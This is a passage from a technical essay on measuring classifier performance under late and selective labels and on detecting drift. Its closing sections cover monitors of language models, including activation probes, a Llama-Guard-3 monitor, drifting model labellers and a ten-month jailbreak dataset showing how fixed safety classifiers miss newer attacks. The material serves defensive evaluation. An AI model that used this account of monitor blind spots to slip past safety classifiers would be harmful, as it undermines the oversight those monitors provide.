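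Leaving out the unsettled messages would not help here, because a message can be labeled harmful on any day but counts as harmless only after three months without a report. After two months, every settled message is harmful, so precision among them is 100%.

Incomplete labels can also look like drift. If 30% of harmful messages are confirmed one month after the month ends, 60% after two months and all of them after three, a chart drawn on 1 October shows a precision of 62% for June, 37% for July and 18% for August, even though the filter has not got worse. The owner can avoid this by measuring each month's precision after the same delay, such as one month after the month ends. A fall from 18% would then mean that either the filter had got worse or confirmation had slowed down.

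The bias doesn't arise if the delay is unrelated to both the label and the prediction, as when messages wait for review in random order. Prati and de Faria found that an error rate computed from the labelled cases is then merely out of date.

Late labels also affect training. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses how many cases a learner needs when it waits only a fixed time for each label. A missing label can be informative. For example, a customer who hasn't bought anything by day 7 is less likely to buy at all. But when one class is much more common than the other, the labels that arrive in time can be a biased sample of the classes, and the missing ones can mislead the learner.

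### Waiting and correcting

The simplest remedy is to wait until the labels are final, but the results are then out of date. If precision is falling by two points a month, a figure that is three months old is six points too high. The service can shorten the wait by redefining the label, for example as "reported within one month". It then has to use this definition in training as well, and it no longer measures harm that people report later.

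Another remedy is to model the delay. If older months show that 60% of harmful messages are confirmed by this age, the owner can divide the 48 confirmed catches by 0.6 to get the correct total, 80. The estimate is noisier than a final count. If each catch has an independent 60% chance of confirmation by then, the estimated precision has a standard error of 5.6 points. A month earlier, when the chance was 30%, the standard error would have been 10.5 points.

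The correction also assumes that people confirm new harmful messages as quickly as old ones. If a new scam is harder to recognise and people have confirmed only half of the catches after two months, the owner gets a precision of 51% instead of 62% by dividing 40 by 0.6 rather than 0.5. Caught and missed messages need separate confirmation rates if people confirm one group sooner.

Prati and de Faria use the classifier's own probabilities in place of missing labels. A flagged message with a calibrated probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a catch and 0.3 of a false alarm. When its label arrives, the program replaces these fractions with the true result. The fractions add no error to the counts on average if the probabilities are well calibrated and, among messages with the same score and prediction, whether a label has arrived does not depend on what the label is.

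Both conditions are hard to meet. Prati and de Faria calibrate the probabilities on cases that already have labels, so the probabilities are too high if harmful cases get their labels sooner than others. In their experiments, the correction recovered the true recall in some real data sets but only partly corrected precision and F1. In a small worked example, recall for one class was 67% with all labels, 88% with stand-ins for the missing labels, and 100% with the labelled cases alone.

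Stand-ins also work only if true labels arrive quickly compared with the length of the period being scored. If the owner scores the filter on the last month of traffic and labels take three months, no true label arrives in time. The score is then an estimate based only on the filter's own confidence scores.

The service could instead pay reviewers to label some messages early. In Gaikwad's analysis, if a share q of n labels arrives in time and the learner obtains B more for randomly chosen cases, the effective sample size rises from nq to nq + B, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 messages and q = 60%, buying 1,000 labels raises it from 6,000 to 7,000. This result is for training and assumes that the learner knows how probable each missing label is. The 1,000 labels are more useful for testing than this increase would imply, because they form a random sample without the bias of the other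 6,000.

### A drift alarm with late labels

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated how delay affects an alarm for falling precision. Their classifier used survey answers from technology workers to predict whether a person had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They generated new respondents from a statistical model of the survey. Over 20 steps, they gradually halved the strength of the link between having a condition that interferes with work and seeking treatment. This is a concept shift because the same answers came to imply a lower chance of treatment.

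Each step had 500 respondents, or 1.7 days' worth at an assumed 300 a day. The alarm went off when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value of 78.3%.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Step 6 |
| One week | 4 | Step 10 |
| One month | 18 | None within 20 steps |
| One year | 219 | None within 20 steps |

With a one-month delay, the simulation raised no alarm because it ended too early. Its 20 steps cover about 33 days, and the alarm would have come at step 24, about a week after the end. A delay in the labels postpones the alarm by the same amount of time. But the classifier stays in use while the alarm is delayed, and with a one-month delay it would have classified another 9,000 people between the drop in precision and the alarm.

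The first alarm may also be partly due to chance. Precision fell to 68.3% at step 6, then returned to about 75% for the next three steps. The classifier flagged about 280 people per step, so each precision estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The lasting drop began only at step 10. If labels arrived one month late, an owner who waited for evidence of a lasting drop would have had it at step 28.

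### Labels that depend on the decision

Prati and de Faria describe the availability of labels with two conditions. The label of case k, which arrived at time k, is available at time t if

k + Δ_k ≤ t and A_k = 1,

where Δ_k is the delay, and A_k is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label and 0 if not. Waiting helps with the first condition only. The second often depends on the classifier's own decision, a situation known as the selective labels problem.

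If reviewers look only at flagged messages, the service can measure precision but not recall, because nobody checks the messages the filter let through. If the filter deletes flagged messages and the only labels are complaints from recipients, the service learns about misses but never about false alarms. Similarly, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan.

Suppose a bank's model rejects 2,000 of 10,000 applicants. Of the 8,000 it approves, 400 default. Of the 2,000 it rejects, 600 would have defaulted, but the bank can't know this. The model's recall is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. In the bank's records, however, every defaulter is someone the model approved, so the measured recall is zero.

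The bank could approve a random 5% of the applicants whom the model rejects. That is 100 loans, of which about 30 will default. Adding these to the records without weighting them gives a recall of 30 out of 430, or 7%, which is too low because the records contain all the approved applicants but only a twentieth of the rejected ones. Each of the 30 therefore has to count 20 times. This gives 600 defaulters among the rejected applicants and the correct recall of 60%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

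Prati and de Faria simulate a design of this kind, in which every approved case eventually gets a label and each rejected case gets one with probability b. They point out that if b is zero, there are no labels to check the stand-ins for rejected cases against.

The bank has to accept the 30 defaults to get this information. The messaging service can get its labels with less harm, because a reviewer can read a blocked message without delivering it. The weights are also correct only if the bank chooses the 5% at random. If loan officers choose them after an interview, they will probably pick better applicants than average, and multiplying by 20 will understate the number of defaulters.

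### Actions that prevent the outcome

A prediction can also lead to an action that changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital's model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would die without extra care, and another 25 patients die whom the model did not flag. Judged by what would happen without extra care, precision is 50% and recall is 80%. The hospital gives the flagged patients extra care, which saves half of the 100. The records then show 50 deaths among the 200 flagged patients and 25 among the rest, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 67%. More effective care would lower both figures further, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

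Retraining on records of patients who got extra care because the earlier model flagged them can do harm. The new model learns that these patients have a moderate risk of death, but their risk is moderate only with the extra care. If the new model no longer flags them and the care stops, more of them will die.

All the labels in this example are complete and correct, so waiting for more labels or labelling a random sample would not solve the problem. The hospital would have to withhold the extra care from some flagged patients at random, which is hard to justify when patients could die. A messaging service that shows a warning next to suspicious messages could more easily omit the warning for a random 1% of them.

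Choosing a label that the action can't affect is often simpler. A reviewer can judge whether a message is a scam, whereas a record of who lost money also depends on whether the warning worked. Records from before the hospital introduced the model also avoid the problem, but they get older every year.

### The audit sample

When reviewers can judge a filter's cases directly, an audit sample deals with both late and selective labels. Each month, the owner draws messages at random from the log of everything the filter scored, and reviewers label them without seeing the filter's predictions. Prati and de Faria note that when the draw is independent of a case's features and prediction, the labelled cases represent the whole stream. The only drawback is a smaller sample, since labelling a random 2% of 100,000 messages leaves 2,000.

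An audit is both a random and a chronological test. It samples one month's traffic at random, so the usual standard error applies to that month's error rate, and all the messages are newer than the training data. It also tests the filter in use, including any refit or new threshold. The owner can combine the results of recent months in the ways described earlier.

Reviewers' labels can differ from the eventual outcome. For example, a reviewer may mark a convincing scam as legitimate two months before its victims report it. The service can measure how often this happens by comparing reviewers' labels for old messages with the final labels.

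If labels for the audited messages are also late, the owner has to look further back to be sure of finding a rare class. Prati and de Faria derive the number of recent messages, W, needed to have at least one labelled example with probability 1 − δ:

W ≥ Δ + ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − pb)),

where p is the share of the class, b is the share of messages that reviewers label and Δ is the delay, measured in messages. With 1% harmful messages, 10% of messages labelled and a delay of 5,000 messages, a 95% chance requires about 8,000 messages. One harmful message is of course far too few to estimate a false negative rate.

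### Uneven sampling

In the first section's example with 100,000 messages, the filter caught 900 harmful ones and missed 100. Those 100 are among the 98,110 messages it did not flag. A plain random audit of 2,000 messages will include only about two of the 100 missed messages.

The owner can draw more heavily from messages that are likely to be informative, provided every message has some chance of selection and the owner records that chance. If message i had a probability π_i of selection, it counts 1/π_i times. The estimated number of misses is then

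Σ 1/π_i, over all the misses that reviewers find.

This is how the bank's 30 defaulters became 600. On average over many draws, the estimate is correct however unevenly the owner samples.

Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages. The table compares two ways of allocating 1,500 labels among the unflagged messages.

| Sample of unflagged messages | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated 100 misses |
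|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from all 98,110 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 500 from the top 5,000, 1,000 from the rest | 8.2 | 50 |

A plain random sample would need about two and a half times as many labels to reduce the standard error to 50. But most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring messages. In about four months out of five, reviewers will find no misses among the 1,000 low-scoring messages they check, and the estimate will be about 80. In the other months they will usually find one, which counts as 93 misses and raises the estimate to about 173.

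Dropping the low-scoring messages from the audit would make the estimate look steadier, but it would leave out the misses the filter is most confident about, which are likely to include any new kind of scam.

### When an audit finds no misses

An audit that finds no misses still gives an upper bound. If a share p of the unflagged messages is harmful, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

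p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 300 clean checks, the owner can be 95% confident that at most 1% of unflagged messages are harmful.

One percent of 98,110 messages is still 981 messages. If the filter catches 900 harmful messages and misses 981, its false negative rate is 52%. The 300 checks without a miss can't rule this out. To show that the false negative rate is below 10%, the owner would need about 2,940 such checks.

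The filter's false negative rate also has to be well below 10% for the filter to have a good chance of passing. If the actual rate is 10%, a sample of 2,940 contains three misses on average and has only a 1 in 20 chance of containing none. If the rate is 1%, the chance of no misses is about three in four.

Finding misses is slow for the same reason. With 100 misses among 98,110 unflagged messages, reviewers read an average of 981 messages to find one. At a minute each, that takes more than 16 hours. To estimate the number of misses to within 20% (one standard error), reviewers need to find about 25, which takes about 24,500 checks. Sampling by score requires fewer checks if the misses tend to have high scores, as in the example above.

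The draws must be spread at random over the whole month. The 3/n bound then holds for that month even if the harmful messages came in bursts. An owner who instead checks 300 messages in a row on a quiet afternoon can easily miss a scam campaign. Prati and de Faria simulated two classes that each made up about 8% of cases but arrived in bursts, and 58% of windows of 60 consecutive cases contained no example of such a class. If the cases had arrived independently, fewer than 1% of windows would have contained none.

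### Auditing releases

Selective labels also arise when developers decide which new versions of a system to release. They may run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their outcomes with everyone else's, or rely on an offline evaluation, which scores the new version on stored tasks. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) analyses a rule that releases a new version if its offline gain is large enough, drops it if the result is bad enough, and otherwise sends it to an A/B test.

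The developers set the limits of this rule using past changes that have both an offline result and an A/B test. In Schultzberg's numerical example, an AI agent answers customers' support requests. The rule is to release a change immediately if the offline score rises by at least 2.9 points, which happens for 14% of changes, and to drop it if the score falls by 3.0 points or more, which happens for 6%. At the upper limit, a change has a 10% chance of failing to improve the share of requests solved.

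Once the rule is in use, only the middle 80% of changes go through A/B tests. If large offline gains stop leading to more solved requests, the results of those tests can look exactly as before. Schultzberg proves that any share of useless or harmful releases, from 0 to 100%, could occur with the same data in the middle range, so no statistical test on those data can determine the actual share.

The developers could extrapolate from the middle range, since the rule depends only on the offline result, which they have on record. Schultzberg contrasts this with the usual selective labels problem, where selection depends on things nobody recorded. But the extrapolation relies on a model of how offline and online gains are related, and the developers can't use the middle range to check whether that model holds for large gains.

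He therefore recommends A/B testing a random fraction of the changes that the rule would release, before releasing them. These audits represent the releases that the rule makes. They are also unusually informative, because under his model a test provides more information about the relationship between offline and online gains when its offline result is further from the average.

The argument is sound, but such audits cover few changes, which limits what they can show. A team that considers 200 changes a year would release 28 under this rule. If it audits a quarter of them and 10% of releases are useless or harmful, there is a 48% chance that all seven audited changes are good. The tests are also noisy. In Schultzberg's example, released changes improve the share of solved requests by 0.38 points on average, and a typical A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. A team would need to pool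 several years of audits to detect anything less than a severe failure. Schultzberg lists the choice of audit rate among the open problems.

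## Detecting drift before the labels arrive

The filter's inputs and scores are available immediately, before the labels arrive, and several kinds of monitor check them for drift. An alarm may mean that the incoming messages have changed, that the filter is making more mistakes, or that the increase in mistakes is large enough for the owner to act. These don't always occur together. For example, the service may carry many Christmas greetings in December that the filter handles as well as any other message. A rise in the error rate from 5.0% to 5.2% may be real but not worth the cost of retraining.

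A change in what people write can also matter when no classifier is at fault. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers propose a monitoring algorithm, PuLSE, and calculate that it could have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the model's behaviour became a public issue. They tested it in hindsight, and someone would still have had to judge how serious the trend was. Frequency is a poor guide to seriousness. The researchers cite a report that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, and argue that such figures can't show the size of the impact.

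### Comparing inputs and scores

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in finance, compares two sets of scores. The owner divides the range of scores into bins and computes the share of reference messages, q_b, and of new messages, p_b, in each bin b. Then

PSI = Σ (p_b − q_b) ln(p_b/q_b).

The index is zero if the shares are identical.

| Score | Reference | New month | Contribution to PSI |
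|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Above 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The total is 0.062. A common rule treats values above 0.2 as a significant shift, so it would not flag this month even though the share of high scores has doubled. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that such rules have no theoretical basis and no known error rates.

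One reason is that the rule ignores sample size. With B bins and samples of n and m messages from the same distribution, the PSI averages about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and 100 messages in each sample, the average is 0.18, so chance alone will often push the PSI past 0.2. With 10,000 messages in each sample, the average is only 0.002.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does take sample size into account. Let F(s) be the share of messages with a score of at most s. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples,

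D = max |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|,

and rejects the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 √(1/n + 1/m). With 1,000 messages in each sample the limit is 0.061, and with 100,000 it is 0.006. A large service will therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant and none had any operational meaning.

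The owner can apply both methods to each input as well as to the scores. Monitoring only the scores avoids alarms about input changes that don't affect the filter's output, but it misses new kinds of message that get ordinary scores.

### Estimating performance from confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses the filter's own probabilities in place of labels for every case, as Prati and de Faria do for cases whose labels are still missing. If p_i is the predicted probability that message i is harmful, then

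estimated precision = average of p_i over the flagged messages,

estimated recall = (sum of p_i over flagged messages)/(sum of p_i over all messages).

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proves that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the average score of the flagged messages gives the share of them that are harmful.

The probabilities have to be calibrated on current traffic, and drift can destroy that calibration. In the earlier example of a base-rate shift, the share of harmful messages fell from 2% to 0.5%, and precision fell from 65% to 31%. If every flagged message had a score of 0.65, which was correct before the shift, CBPE would still estimate a precision of 65% afterwards. In this case, counting the flagged messages would reveal a change, because their number falls from 2,780 to 1,445.

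Average thresholded confidence (ATC) doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Define the filter's confidence in a message as the probability it gives to its own answer. The method has two steps:

1. On labelled reference messages, find the confidence level t for which the share of messages below t equals the error rate.
2. On new messages, use the share below t as the estimated error rate.

If the filter got 5% of the reference messages wrong and 5% had a confidence below 0.8, then the threshold t is 0.8. If 8% of next month's messages fall below 0.8, the estimated error rate is 8%. The estimate is right only if low confidence and mistakes remain equally common. If the filter misclassifies a new scam with high confidence, the estimated error rate will be too low.

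### Detectors that count errors

Other detectors use the errors themselves and therefore need labels. The drift detection method (DDM) computes the running error rate p_i after i labelled cases and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min,

and reports drift when the left-hand side reaches p_min + 3 s_min.

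Suppose the filter misclassifies 5% of its first 2,000 audited messages, which sets the drift level at about 6.5%. If the error rate then jumps to 10%, DDM needs about 500 more labels to report drift, because it averages the new errors with the old ones. After 10,000 messages at 5%, it would need almost 1,000 more labels.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, forgets old results. It keeps a window of n recent results and compares the average error in its older part with that in its newer part, for different dividing points. If the averages differ by more than

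√(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1,

it drops the older part. Here n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of results in the two parts, and δ sets how cautious the test is. Han and colleagues' rule for choosing how many months of audits to average works on a similar principle.

These detectors measure what the owner cares about, but they can start only when labels arrive.

### A change that no unlabelled monitor can detect

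Suppose the service carries 1,000 messages a day, of which 50 are gambling advertisements. The filter gives each advertisement a probability of harm close to zero, so it flags none of them. On 1 June, the service bans gambling advertisements, but people keep sending the same mix of messages.

| | 31 May | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling advertisements | 50 | 50 |
| PSI of inputs and of scores | 0 | 0 |
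| Mistakes estimated by CBPE | 19 | 19 |
| Actual mistakes | 19 | 69 |

The actual number of mistakes more than triples, and nothing else in the table changes. Any monitor that doesn't use new labels has the same limitation, because its result depends only on the inputs and on scores that the filter computes from them. If the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of the result, so the chance of an alarm is the same as the chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day.

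Adding a second model doesn't help, although Solozobov rates disagreement between models as a moderately good indicator of concept shift. Two fixed models disagree on the same kinds of message before and after the ban, so their rate of disagreement stays the same too. The rate could change if the service retrained one of them on June's labels, but then the monitor would depend on labels.

Real concept shifts often change the inputs in some way too. Advertisers might respond to the ban by disguising their messages, which could set off an input monitor. The monitor would be detecting the disguise, so advertisers who ignored the ban would not set it off.

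### Repeated tests and e-values

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. If an owner runs one every day for 30 days and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Testing 52 inputs once each would give 93%. The owner can divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, but this makes each test much less sensitive and requires deciding in advance when to stop.

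A sequential test allows the owner to check after every message, for as long as necessary. One kind works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has got worse. Suppose the hypothesis is that the filter's error rate is at most 5%. Let x_i be 1 if the filter gets audited message i wrong and 0 otherwise. The owner starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each message by the e-value

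e_i = 1 + λ_i (x_i − 0.05).

The size of the bet, λ_i, may depend only on earlier messages and must be small enough that e_i can't be negative. If the error rate is at most 5%, the expected value of e_i is at most 1, so the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An owner who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

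With λ = 1.05, each mistake doubles the wealth and each correct answer reduces it by about 5%. If the error rate is 10% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 150 messages.

If the error rate stays at 5% for the first 500 messages, however, the wealth typically shrinks to about 0.0002 before the change, and the alarm then takes about 550 messages. To reduce this delay, the owner can bet little while the evidence is weak, or measure growth from the lowest point the wealth has reached, so that old losses don't count. With the second method, Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms, so the owner has to set the alarm level another way, such as by simulation.

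### Tests on fraud and loan data

Solozobov tested monitors that don't need labels on 590,540 online purchases over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days, then monitored the next five 30-day periods with the population stability index (PSI) of its scores, the PSI of 52 inputs and measures of its uncertainty. He then altered the data in three ways. The first added random noise to three inputs, the second added noise and flipped some labels, and the third left the inputs alone but relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate.

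| Alteration | F1, first period | F1, third | F1, fifth | Periods detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.142 | – |
| Noise in three inputs | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and flipped labels | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled, same inputs | 0.162 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In the first period, the noise did not lower F1, but it pushed the input monitor to the end of its scale. In the fifth, relabelling reduced F1 almost to zero without affecting the monitors. F1 fell partly because the relabelling left only 0.2% of purchases labelled as fraud. The result of 0 out of 5 was certain in advance, since the monitors never use the labels.

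Solozobov counted a change as detected if his combined monitoring score was more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the change. The results of 5 out of 5 are therefore less impressive than they look, because the owner of a deployed classifier has no unaltered copy of the period to compare with.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* applies similar monitors to 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018 and compares each later year with 2008. The next table shows the results before any alteration.

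| Year | PSI of inputs | PSI of scores | Monitors above their cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 2 of 4 |
| 2011 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 3 of 4 |
| 2012 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 4 of 4 |
| 2018 | 1.96 | 0.76 | 4 of 4 |

The cut-off for both kinds of PSI was 0.25. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much that the input monitor gave an alarm every year. In the nine-year study described earlier, which used loans from the same platform, a fixed model's AUC declined only after 2012. That model had different training data, but the comparison suggests that some of these alarms came years before any decline in ranking performance.

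All four monitors are already above their cut-offs, so an additional problem is hard to notice. Adding heavy noise to three inputs raised the input PSI for 2013 only from 1.89 to 1.94. The score PSI rose from 1.03 to 1.21, while the other two monitors moved slightly toward their cut-offs. Flipping the labels of a quarter of the loans changed none of the four monitors. Comparing each year with the one before would probably produce fewer alarms, but it could miss a slow drift that adds up over a decade.

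The study also multiplies the evidence from each year together, as is done with e-values, and the product passes 20 by 2018. Ville's inequality doesn't apply here, because nothing guarantees that the yearly factors average at most 1 when there is no drift. The study calls the product a heuristic indicator.

### A monitor for a safety classifier

Sandoval and Topcu monitored Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that labels a user's prompt and a language model's answer as safe or unsafe. They trained two small models on its internal state, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct. The monitor counts how many verdicts have an estimated probability below 0.95 and below 0.5. It keeps a running total of the evidence for drift, which grows when low estimates are more frequent than in the first 2,000 items, and tracks how far the total has risen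 from its lowest point so far. Sandoval and Topcu set the alarm levels by replaying those 2,000 items in 4,000 simulated streams.

They produced the shifts by mixing new material into recorded traffic. The data set sorts harmful content into categories such as fraud and disinformation, and the researchers left ten of these out when they trained the small models. In each test they added items from one of the ten, raising its share of traffic steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran ten tests per category, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100. At the median alarm, the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, which corresponds to about 7,300 items into the rise, about 420 of them from the new category.

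The monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without a shift (16%), below the 30% the researchers had allowed. The 90 streams are random versions of a single stream, so they are weak evidence of how the rate would vary with other traffic. If the 16% rate held for a service that checks 100,000 items a month and restarts the monitor every 19,000 items, the service would get about 0.8 false alarms a month.

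| Monitor | Shifts detected | Median share of new category at alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated correctness | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC, adapted | not reported | not reported | 90 of 90 |

The KS test also detected every shift, a little later but without false alarms. A more sensitive setting might have removed the delay, so these results don't show that estimating correctness detects drift better than comparing scores. ATC failed because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% in later traffic, although the researchers had introduced no shift. They had adapted ATC for continuous monitoring. With a stricter limit, it raised only 8 false alarms in 90 streams.

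All 100 shifts changed the inputs but not the policy that defined "unsafe", so the tests provide no evidence that the monitor would detect a policy change. The researchers also introduced one category at a time on a fixed schedule, and they list drift in live use as untested.

### When the labeller is a model

Sandoval and Topcu took their reference labels from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 93% of the items in this traffic. They stored its labels once, so the labeller couldn't change during the experiment. A service that uses such a model for monthly audits doesn't have this protection, because the provider may update the model without notice.

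A small change in the labeller can make the filter appear to miss far more harmful messages. In the first section's example, the filter catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages among 100,000. Suppose an update makes the labeller mark 1% of the 99,000 harmless messages as harmful. That adds about 980 apparent misses and 10 apparent catches, so the measured false negative rate rises from 10% to 54%.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a check for language models that score the quality of another system's answers. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items, the anchors. At regular intervals, the current labeller scores a randomly chosen anchor. If its score is y and the human score is h, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

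g = (y − h + 1)/2.

Let q_0 be the average gap for the original labeller over all anchors. The test bets separately on a rise and a fall, using

e = 1 + λ(g − q_0) and e = 1 + λ(q_0 − g),

and sets the size of each bet from past gaps. If there are R quality criteria, it makes 2R series of bets and raises an alarm when the wealth in any of them reaches 2R/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α. With five criteria and α = 10%, the alarm level is 100.

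The anchors and their human scores never change, so a new pattern in the gaps can only come from the labeller. In Li's main experiments, the labeller scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. He simulated streams of 1,200 items and, after 300 items, either switched to another, slightly more lenient Gemini model or gave the original model a stricter prompt. The table compares the e-value test with two older methods on the same anchor scores. Each cell gives results for two data sets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries.

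| Method | False alarms without a change | Lenient model detected | Strict prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Z-test after every score, at 5% | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The repeated z-test detected changes quickly, but it raised a false alarm in most streams without a change. After tuning on 60 extra streams, Page–Hinkley, a classical method that adds up deviations from the average, rarely raised false alarms but usually missed the lenient model. The e-values needed no tuning streams but were slow, with a median delay of about 500 items for the lenient model.

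The delay matters because a stricter labeller also makes the monitored system look worse. Li blames the labeller if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within a set number of items after it. When a shift towards harsher scores was simulated on the chatbot answers, this rule wrongly concluded that the system had changed in 48 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, and in none with 200 anchors and a check every five items.

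If both the labeller and the system change, Li's rule attributes the change only to the labeller, so the owner still has to check the system with a labeller known to be sound. The test also has little power to detect a change that affects only one topic, because it pools all the anchors. The human labels can become outdated too. After the ban on gambling advertisements, a labeller that applies the new policy correctly will disagree with anchors labelled in May, so the service has to relabel those anchors and restart the test.

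### From an alarm to a labelled check

After an alarm, it is better to collect labels early than to retrain straight away. The owner can first look for a technical cause, such as an input that has stopped arriving, and check the labeller against its anchors. Reviewers should then label a random sample of messages that arrived after the alarm. The messages that set it off are a biased sample, because an unusual run of messages is more likely to trigger an alarm.

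The sample size determines how small an increase in error the check can detect. With 300 labels and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the check can usually distinguish 5% from 10%, but not from 6%. The owner should decide beforehand how large an increase would justify retraining, a new threshold or recalibration.

Sandoval and Topcu followed each of 100 drift alarms with labelled checks. They retrained the small models on 300 labelled items, tested them on another 300, and allowed up to four attempts. They accepted a new version if, compared with before the shift, recall had fallen by at most five points and false alarms on safe items had risen by at most five. They succeeded in 79 cases, and the median number of labels used across all 100 was 600. But in 35 of the 79, the new version had no better recall than the old one on the same test items, so the labels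 gave little reason to replace the old version even though the shift was real.

The test samples were small, so recall had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In one of the other 21 cases, the retrained models failed on a sample of 300 items, only 47 of them unsafe, but passed on a sample of 2,820. A borderline result is therefore a reason to label more items before attempting a larger repair.

Checks that depend on alarms can also miss changes. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another and updated the monitor's reference traffic after each successful repair. In two of five sequences, the last category raised no alarm. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so the researchers couldn't tell whether that category had done harm. The messaging service therefore needs regular random audits even when no monitor has raised an alarm. If it audits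 on the first of each month and reviewers take a week, the filter's failure to enforce a ban on gambling advertisements could go unnoticed for more than five weeks.

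## Testing monitors of language models

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually run monitors alongside it. A monitor is a classifier that flags requests or answers the company doesn't allow, such as help with a cyberattack. As with the messaging service's filter, its builders can test it on randomly chosen cases or on cases later than those it was trained on. But a monitor can become outdated even if the language model's users stay the same, because the company keeps updating the model.

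To build a monitor that reads text, the company can train a small language model on labelled conversations or give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging each prompt.

Other monitors, called probes, read the model's activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. The model splits a prompt into n tokens and computes a list of numbers x_j for each token j at each of its layers. A simple linear probe uses one layer and computes the score

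s = (1/n) Σ w · x_j + b.

A probe computes a score s from the model's activations, using weights w and a constant b, and flags the prompt if s reaches a threshold. The builders fit w and b to labelled prompts. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

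After a monitor is deployed, users bring new topics and kinds of document. Attackers look for prompts that get past the monitor, and try others when it blocks them. The company also updates the model, which can change both its answers and its activations. A chronological test covers new behaviour by users and attackers if the later prompts contain it, but it covers a model update only if the updated model processed those prompts.

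### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get answers that a model's safety training would normally prevent. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They trained a text classifier on the first month and tested it on the rest. The classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

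They also retrained the classifier every week, using either human labels or its own. For the second method, they had the current version classify the week's prompts, added those prompts to the training data with its verdicts as labels, and trained the next version. This method needs no human labels after the first month. The table shows the share of attacks missed over the whole test period.

| Training | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at 0.1% |
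|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

All three versions classified the same later prompts. The retrained versions missed almost no attacks, so the later attacks weren't inherently harder, and the fixed classifier's misses came mainly from outdated training data. The size of the gap between the fixed and retrained versions is less certain, because the fixed classifier's result had a margin of error of two percentage points over ten training runs, and all ten runs used the same attacks.

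### Retraining on the monitor's own labels

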